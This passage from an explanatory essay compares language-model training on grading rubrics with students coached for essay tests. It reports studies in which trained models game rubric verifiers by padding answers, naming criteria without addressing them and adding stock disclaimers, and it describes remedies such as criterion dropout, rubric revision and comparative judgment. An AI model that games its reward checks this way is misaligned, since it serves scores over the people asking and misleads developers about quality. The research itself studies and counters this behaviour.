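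This may explain part of the fall in the ratings for factual correctness. The judges had no rubric for the individual question, but they had general instructions to count false claims. An answer with one or two minor errors should get a 5 for correctness, and one with three or four should get a 3. Under the same instructions, a long list with several errors should score lower than a short, accurate answer. That rule is sensible for medical advice, since a patient may act on any of the false claims, but it means that the 78.4 per cent partly reflects the researchers' view of how to weigh errors against completeness.

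The other three training runs also produced answers that judges without the rubric liked less. Overall quality fell about twice as much with the weak verifier as with the strong one in medicine, and about five times as much in science. The trained model did best in science with the strong verifier, but won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons there.

The reversal was much milder on HealthBench questions. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 407 of the 718 questions where neither comparison ended in a tie. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's criteria, which give 22.5 per cent of their weight to avoiding faults. That weighting can't explain the ratings, because the judges who gave the ratings did not see the criteria and the model was not trained on them. A likelier reason is that training lengthened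 the model's answers to these questions by only about two-thirds.

All the judges in the study were language models. The panel agreed with medical and science experts about as much as human graders agree with each other. However, the experts judged whether answers met individual criteria, so this comparison supports the findings about verifier error better than the preference for the untrained model. Because of the cost, the researchers trained the model only once in each setting, and a second run might have given somewhat different figures.

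### A repeat in medicine, science, dialogue and writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), by a separate team, repeated the comparison with a different model, trained three times in each subject. For medicine, it used two measures. Coverage was the HealthBench score under each question's own criteria. Appropriateness was the score under a set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states clearly that someone needs emergency care.

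Training with the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In one test, the whole message was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, and the judge found that the answer met neither of the two physician criteria. One criterion was to avoid an emergency referral so wordy that it might distract the user from seeking care.

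The researchers also had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. The table gives the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model's answer.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

The medical result supports Mahmoud and colleagues. In science, the answers were more complete than before but less focused, and the two judges disagreed about whether the completeness was worth the extra length. Which model is preferred can therefore depend heavily on the judge, even without a rubric.

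In writing, the subject closest to school essays, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. The researchers could not explain why the results for writing were so different. Rubric training may improve a small model's prose, but language models can also be too generous to fluent text, as Karjus and colleagues noted, so human readers need to confirm the result.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also disputes that missing criteria are the main cause. It attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for a missed essential, as in answer C about the ankle. The paper tests this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

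The model was then trained on the same medical criteria, word for word, but in groups that earned credit only if the answer met every criterion in the group. Appropriateness reached 34.9 instead of 26.0, which recovered about a third of the loss. Halving the maximum answer length had almost no effect, so length alone did not explain the loss.

Another of their results fits the explanation that the rubrics were incomplete. They kept the weighted sum but added a criterion requiring the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, nearly as large a gain as grouping produced. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the added criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. Still, the result suggests that the weighted sum and the missing criteria both contributed to the drop in appropriateness, and neither change brought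 it back to 54.1.

The judge for appropriateness was again a language model. It scored 0.62 on a measure of agreement with physicians' earlier decisions about the same kind of criteria, while the average physician scored 0.65. Neither this team nor Mahmoud and colleagues had people compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

### How trained models resemble coached students

Trained models and coached students both write more, and their longer work tends to score higher. E-rater could reward repetition alone, whereas a verifier that checks a list gives credit only for new items. Padding for a verifier therefore tends to consist of extra facts, warnings and suggestions, which can make it harder to recognise as padding.

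Both also include features because the scorer lists them. Tom's three examples got full marks without supporting his claim, and a medical model can raise its score by naming a test or a disease without discussing it. The model's answers resemble the interviews of the medical students who outscored experienced doctors on checklists.

Boilerplate is the closest match to shell text in essays. Advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical question, just as shell text fits almost any essay topic. In the run with the strong verifier, the model went from meeting 25.6 per cent of the criteria for safety disclaimers to meeting 60.4 per cent, the largest increase of any category. Human raters at ETS could disregard shell text, but a verifier must credit a disclaimer whenever the rubric lists one, even if the disclaimer doesn't help the person who asked.

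### Where the comparison breaks down

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 12,519 questions on each of five passes, or about a million scored answers, while a student might write a few dozen practice essays before a test. With that many attempts, training can find weaknesses in the scoring that a student would never come across, such as the bonus for self-praise that took hundreds of steps to have an effect. A coaching school comes closer because it can pool the results of thousands of students, but it usually gets a single score for each essay and has to guess what earned it.

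Students also usually know the criteria, or have a teacher who does. The models in Mahmoud and colleagues' study were given only the question during training. Only the verifier had the rubric, so it influenced the models only through the reward.

The researchers also tried giving the criteria to the untrained medical model as instructions. The panel scored it 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the criteria and a peak of 0.38 after training with the weak verifier. The model could already do most of what the criteria required when given them. Much of what it learned from training must therefore have been a general sense of what medical rubrics tend to reward.

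This makes the habit harder to confine to tests. A student who knows she is writing for a marker can follow Perelman's advice and use such tricks only then, but a model that has learned to answer every question as if it were graded on a rubric will also use them when a worried parent asks about a fever.

Intent is the hardest point to compare between students and models. Students can game a rubric knowingly, or they can sincerely believe that a third example makes an essay better. The training procedure is enough to explain the models' behaviour, because it makes answers with above-average rewards more probable whether or not anything in the model corresponds to a wish to fool the verifier. Wang and colleagues had themselves added a reward for self-praise, so the models' praise of their own answers need not reflect an intent to flatter an examiner. These experiments measured what the models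 wrote and did not test for intent.

The difference affects how the problem can be corrected. A teacher can explain to Tom that his examples don't support his claim, and he may write a better essay next time. A user can ask a model for a shorter answer and often get one, but the model will go back to long answers in the next conversation unless a developer changes the model or its standing instructions.

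## Changing the criteria or the method of judgment to make gaming harder

A developer who wants focused answers, or an examiner who wants better arguments, can change what earns marks. They can make the criteria harder to predict, revise them when a weakness appears, deduct marks for faults, or compare whole pieces of writing instead of scoring each on separate criteria.

### Tests that teachers can predict

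Teachers can drill pupils only on what they expect a test to contain. In *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era*, Jennings and Bearak (2014) used pupils' results on individual questions in three states' mathematics and reading tests to study how predictable the tests were under No Child Left Behind, the US federal law that held schools to account for their results. The tests consistently covered some of the states' standards and left out others, and a few standards usually accounted for a substantial share of the points. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up more of the test in earlier years.

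Jennings and Bearak took this as a sign that teachers concentrated on the standards that usually appeared on the test. That is the most likely reason, although test makers may also favour standards that schools would have taught thoroughly anyway. If teachers did this, a test that drew on the whole list of standards would give them less reason to skip any.

An essay test could vary its tasks, as ETS did on the GRE, or its criteria. An exam board could publish ten criteria and score only five, chosen after the students had finished. If spelling were left out, students who had memorised a list of difficult words would get no credit for their spelling, but neither would students who had worked honestly at it all year.

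### Leaving out part of the rubric at random

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues tried this approach on language models. Their method, Rubric Dropout, changes one part of ordinary rubric training:

1. For each question, the program picks a random share of the criteria to ignore, always keeping at least three.
2. The model writes 16 answers, and the program scores all of them on the criteria that remain.
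3. The training procedure compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the model as usual.
4. At the next step, the program makes a new random choice.

The reward becomes

reward = weight of the kept criteria that the answer meets ÷ total weight of the kept criteria.

All 16 answers have to share the same criteria. Otherwise one could come out ahead just because it drew easier ones.

A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can meet the criterion "well organised" on any question. Under dropout, this trick earns nothing whenever that criterion is missing. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 10 points on a single heavily weighted criterion, and another beats it by one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of dropping out, both leads average 5 points, but the first is always either 10 or 0, while the second usually falls between 3 and 7. Training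 therefore gets a fairly steady signal in favour of broad improvement and an erratic one in favour of the single trick. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as intuition and don't claim to have demonstrated it.

The table compares scores from the cheap judge used in training with scores from a stronger judge. The figures are averages for the largest model late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

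| Subject | Criteria dropped | Stronger judge's score | Gap between the judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | None | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science | None | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | About 30% | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Science | About 50% | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout narrowed the gap by nearly 8 points in science and by only 2 in medicine. It mostly slowed the decline that sets in once a model starts exploiting its judge. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could check regularly with the stronger judge would have done better to stop training at the peak. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't run those checks, because it needs no extra judging.

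Yang and colleagues trained almost every version only once. They trained a smaller medical model twice with half the criteria dropped, and it averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. The same model without dropout scored 23.2, so the second run showed no benefit. None of the medical gains was larger than the 3.1-point difference between those two runs, so some of them may be luck. The 7-point gain in science is harder to explain that way. In medicine, the largest model scored slightly lower with 60 per cent of the criteria dropped than with none dropped, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters in an answer.

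Repetition within a rubric also weakens the method. One training rubric has 16 criteria for a question about the usual age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Several of them ask for much the same age range, and one requires each of two synonymous medical terms to appear at least twice. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an even chance of dropping out, all three drop out only one time in eight.

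The researchers therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a block. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons, but the largest gain was over the worse of two repeated runs of ordinary dropout. Block dropout scored slightly lower than the better run.

Neither version can add a criterion missing from the rubric. If a medical rubric has no criterion for staying relevant, a random half of its criteria won't include one either.

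### Rewriting the rubric while the model trains

Two methods from October 2026 change the criteria themselves. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, first asked how often a judge gives credit for something an answer doesn't contain. In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gave it credit.

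To measure this, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. Of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82 per cent of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements from the same answers, as a control, the judges gave credit in 93 and 95 per cent of cases respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the rates by only 11 and 25 percentage points relative to the control.

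MetaRubric addresses gaming in two alternating phases. While the model trains, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The answer receives the lowest of the three. Each question is also paired with a version that changes one relevant fact, such as a patient's age, so that a stock answer is less likely to suit both. The reward increases if a separate small model can answer factual questions using only what the trained model wrote.

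At the end of each stage, the program moves weight towards the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often. It also rewrites ambiguous wording; for instance, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A revision takes effect only if it brings the judge's assessments closer to those of a reference panel on a separate set of answers, and a reviewing model confirms that the original requirement hasn't changed. In one run on medical conversations, the program revised 45 per cent of the 10,448 criteria.

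Across three small models, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of research questions with an answer key, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO training. Much of that gain may have little to do with rubrics, because Fan and Yoon also tried three variants of the training procedure, and the best of these came within 2 points of MetaRubric for every model and within 0.2 points for one.

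It is also unclear whether MetaRubric produces a better rubric. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model with the final rubric from the start, it scored 9.04 for accuracy on hard medical questions, compared with 10.56 for ordinary training and 13.02 for the full method. They suggest that the revisions help because each one addresses the model's current mistakes. That is plausible, but they ran each kind of training only once, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

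### Attacking the rubric before training starts

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Rubric Dropout team) look for weaknesses in a rubric before training any model on it. An attacker model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. Asked for the capital of France, it might answer that the capital is Paris and that Paris is in Asia, which would get full marks if the rubric checks only the name of the city.

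A verifier confirms that the bad answer received the full score, and a separate judge confirms that its fault matters. Another model then repairs the rubric. The repair counts only if the bad answer fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the new wording. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. ETS's 2001 study, in which experts tried to trick e-rater, was a similar exercise done by hand.

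The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model had written directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 77.1 per cent for the repaired rubrics and 74.0 per cent for the best competing method. On one group of questions, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so most of the improvement there must have come from better criteria rather than more of them.

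Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small models on rubrics from different methods. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For one model, the strongest rival method won slightly more often on raw preference but fell behind after an adjustment for length, which suggests that its wins came partly from longer responses. The researchers call these results indirect evidence that their rubrics are harder to exploit, which is reasonable because they didn't measure exploitation itself.

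An attacker may miss weaknesses that a model in training finds by chance over many thousands of attempts. MetaRubric works from the trained model's own answers, so it finds a weakness only after the model has begun learning to exploit it. A developer could use both methods, but both rely on language models to decide what counts as a fault, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

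### Why faults are harder to list than merits

Training rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes, so an obvious remedy is to deduct marks for padding, errors and irrelevance. These penalties are hard to specify because an answer can go wrong in countless ways, whereas its merits mostly follow from the question. Someone writing a rubric for a question about the capital of France will think to reward "Paris" but has no reason to add a penalty for mentioning Asia.

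*Rubric Armor* provides some evidence that imagining faults in advance is not enough. In one version, the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer that had them, and the repair model worked from the description. Most of the gain from repair disappeared, with accuracy at 71.7 per cent compared with 70.1 per cent for unrepaired rubrics. On one set of difficult conversations, accuracy fell from 74.7 to 69.1 per cent, below that of the unrepaired rubrics. The researchers think the criteria against imagined faults penalised good answers.

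Listing faults is easier when there is a fixed source to check answers against. For PubMedQA, Fan and Yoon used three criteria that reward an answer and three that penalise it. The penalties are for making claims the research abstract doesn't support, contradicting or overstating its findings, and giving no specific reason. A judge can check for each of these faults by reading the abstract, but has no such document for a parent's question about a fever.

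A general penalty avoids the need for a list. Fan and Yoon multiply the rubric reward by (1 + Q) ÷ 2, where Q is the lowest of three scores, from 0 to 1, for relevance, coherence and concision. For example, a focused answer with a rubric reward of 0.6 and a Q of 1 keeps its full reward. A padded answer with a rubric reward of 0.8 drops to 0.48 if the judge gives it a Q of 0.2, but only to 0.64 if a more lenient judge gives it 0.6, which is enough to beat the focused answer. The penalty therefore depends on how well the judge recognises padding. Every version in Fan and Yoon's comparison of components included this penalty, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

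Penalties also have drawbacks. Yang and colleagues point out that somebody has to write the negative criteria. Penalties also encourage caution, because the safest way to avoid errors is to say less. NAPLAN guards against this problem in spelling by counting difficult words.

Exam boards can leave some faults to a later check, such as e-rater's advisories or the human experts Pearson added to PTE Academic, but a person then has to read the suspicious essays.

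### Choosing the better of two scripts

Comparative judgment does away with the list altogether. A judge sees two scripts side by side and chooses the better one, without giving either a mark. Different judges see different pairs. A statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, then turns all their choices into a scale on which

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

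Two scripts with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. The software finds the scores that make the judges' choices most probable. If 20 judges compared Nora's essay about buses with Tom's and 15 chose Nora's, her score would be about 1.1 higher than his. Judges never compare most pairs of scripts directly, but the model can place them on one scale through their comparisons with other scripts.

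This removes the easiest way to get a high mark. Tom no longer gets 3 points for having three examples, and a judge who finds his essay empty can choose the other essay.

In England, the method spread partly because schools disliked the official assessment of writing. According to No More Marking's *8 years of maintaining standards in Primary Writing in England & Wales*, the company, which sells comparative judgment to schools, started in the summer of 2016 with 5 schools and 256 pupils. It has since assessed more than 2 million pieces of writing. Wheadon, Barmby and colleagues (2020), in *A comparative judgement approach to the large-scale assessment of primary writing*, describe a trial in 2017–18 with 55,599 primary pupils. Teachers did the judging, and a procedure called anchoring kept them from inflating their own pupils' scores. Reliability averaged between 0.85 and 0.91 across the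 year groups. (A reliability of 1 would mean that chance had played no part in the scores.)

To get figures like that, judges have to look at each script many times. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, cite an analysis of 49 assessments in which a script needed about 12 comparisons on average for a reliability of 0.70 and about 17 for 0.80. They also cite evidence that judging a text by comparison takes less than a fifth of the time needed to mark it on its own. At a fifth of the usual time each, 17 comparisons take longer than three ordinary markings.

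Their own trial had similar results. University students judged 183 short texts in which Belgian primary pupils explained to an alien what a school is. In each of two groups, six students made 225 comparisons each, at about a minute a pair, which took each student about four hours. Two other students scored all the texts by comparing each one with five sample texts of known quality, and they also needed about four hours each. Comparative judgment therefore took about 24 hours per group, and the method with sample texts took about 8. The resulting scores agreed closely.

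Schools can save teachers time by having software make most of the comparisons. No More Marking's *Innovative Assessment for Schools* recommends that AI make 90 per cent of the judgments. AI then judges each script 18 times and people judge it twice, typically for 10 to 15 minutes of teacher time. Combining many judgments helps to cancel out the quirks of individual teachers, but not a bias that the AI brings to every comparison, such as the preference for fluent prose over sound reasoning that some researchers have found in language models.

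### Neatness, length and the judge's own criteria

People who compare handwritten pages may be swayed by how the pages look. Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, investigated appearance, handwriting, spelling and missing answers as features that might influence judges even though they aren't part of the construct. *Compare the marking*, a secondary school's account of its own trial published by the Chartered College of Teaching, gives handwriting as one explanation for odd judgments. Bouwer and colleagues' trial used typed copies of the students' texts with the spelling corrected, which protected the scores from this bias, but the trial therefore can't show how large the bias is in a school.

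Asking judges how they decide does little to show whether superficial features influence them. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements?* reports that judges in some pilot exercises with exam scripts seldom mentioned such features. But few examiners would say that they had chosen a script because it was neater, and some may not know that they did. The same judges mostly worked question by question and relied on what the mark scheme required, so removing the rubric does not necessarily stop judges from applying it.

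There is less direct evidence about length. Raters who give holistic scores tend to favour longer essays, and a judge who spends a minute on a pair has little time to check whether the extra paragraphs add anything. Gunjal and colleagues noted that models trained on people's choices between two chatbot answers also tend to prefer longer answers. The effect on school essays may be different.

*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* finds the usual arguments for the method incomplete and inconsistent. It disputes some defenders' claim that comparative judgment is inherently valid because the judges are experts. Expert judges can agree with one another and still all overrate confident prose.

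The method may also suit stories by young children better than arguments by older students. No More Marking's *How reliably can we judge writing?* reports that its assessments are less precise for older pupils and that teachers take longer to judge their writing, probably because there is more to consider. The secondary school decided that its first task, an analytical essay on *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, had been too ambitious.

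No More Marking's *Comparative Judgement compared with traditional writing assessments* reports that comparative judgement gives broadly similar results to rubrics, and often fairer ones where the two differ. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but Humphry also found that the two methods ranked NAPLAN scripts in nearly the same order. The choice of method may therefore make little difference to the results of students who aren't gaming the assessment. The main benefit of comparative judgement would come from what teachers do once there is no list of criteria to teach to, which a comparison of scores on the same scripts can't measure.

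### What learners lose

These remedies work largely by making it harder for writers to know what will earn marks, which is also the main objection to them. A student scored on a secret half of the criteria can't tell whether she did badly or was unlucky. If examiners rewrite the criteria every year, scores are hard to compare across years, and students may prepare from the wrong version. A beginner can't learn from a warning against padding where development ends and padding begins. Comparative judgment places students on a scale but gives them no advice about how to move up it. Students with experienced teachers would have an advantage, as they would under Sadler's alternative to preset criteria.

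The objection is much weaker when the writer is a language model in training. Nobody's place at university depends on the model's reward, and the luck of which criteria count averages out over hundreds of training steps, whereas a student may sit the exam only once. Results for Rubric Dropout are therefore a poor guide to what would be acceptable in schools.

The sample texts in the Belgian trial suggest a compromise. The five samples had scores of 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130, with notes on the strengths and weaknesses of each, and raters could give any score in between. Students could read the same samples before they write and see what better work looks like without getting a list of features to include. Bouwer and colleagues found that raters using this method kept their scores too close to the middle of the scale, so the scores separated the best and worst texts less well. If a school published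 its samples, some students would probably also memorise the one that scored 130.
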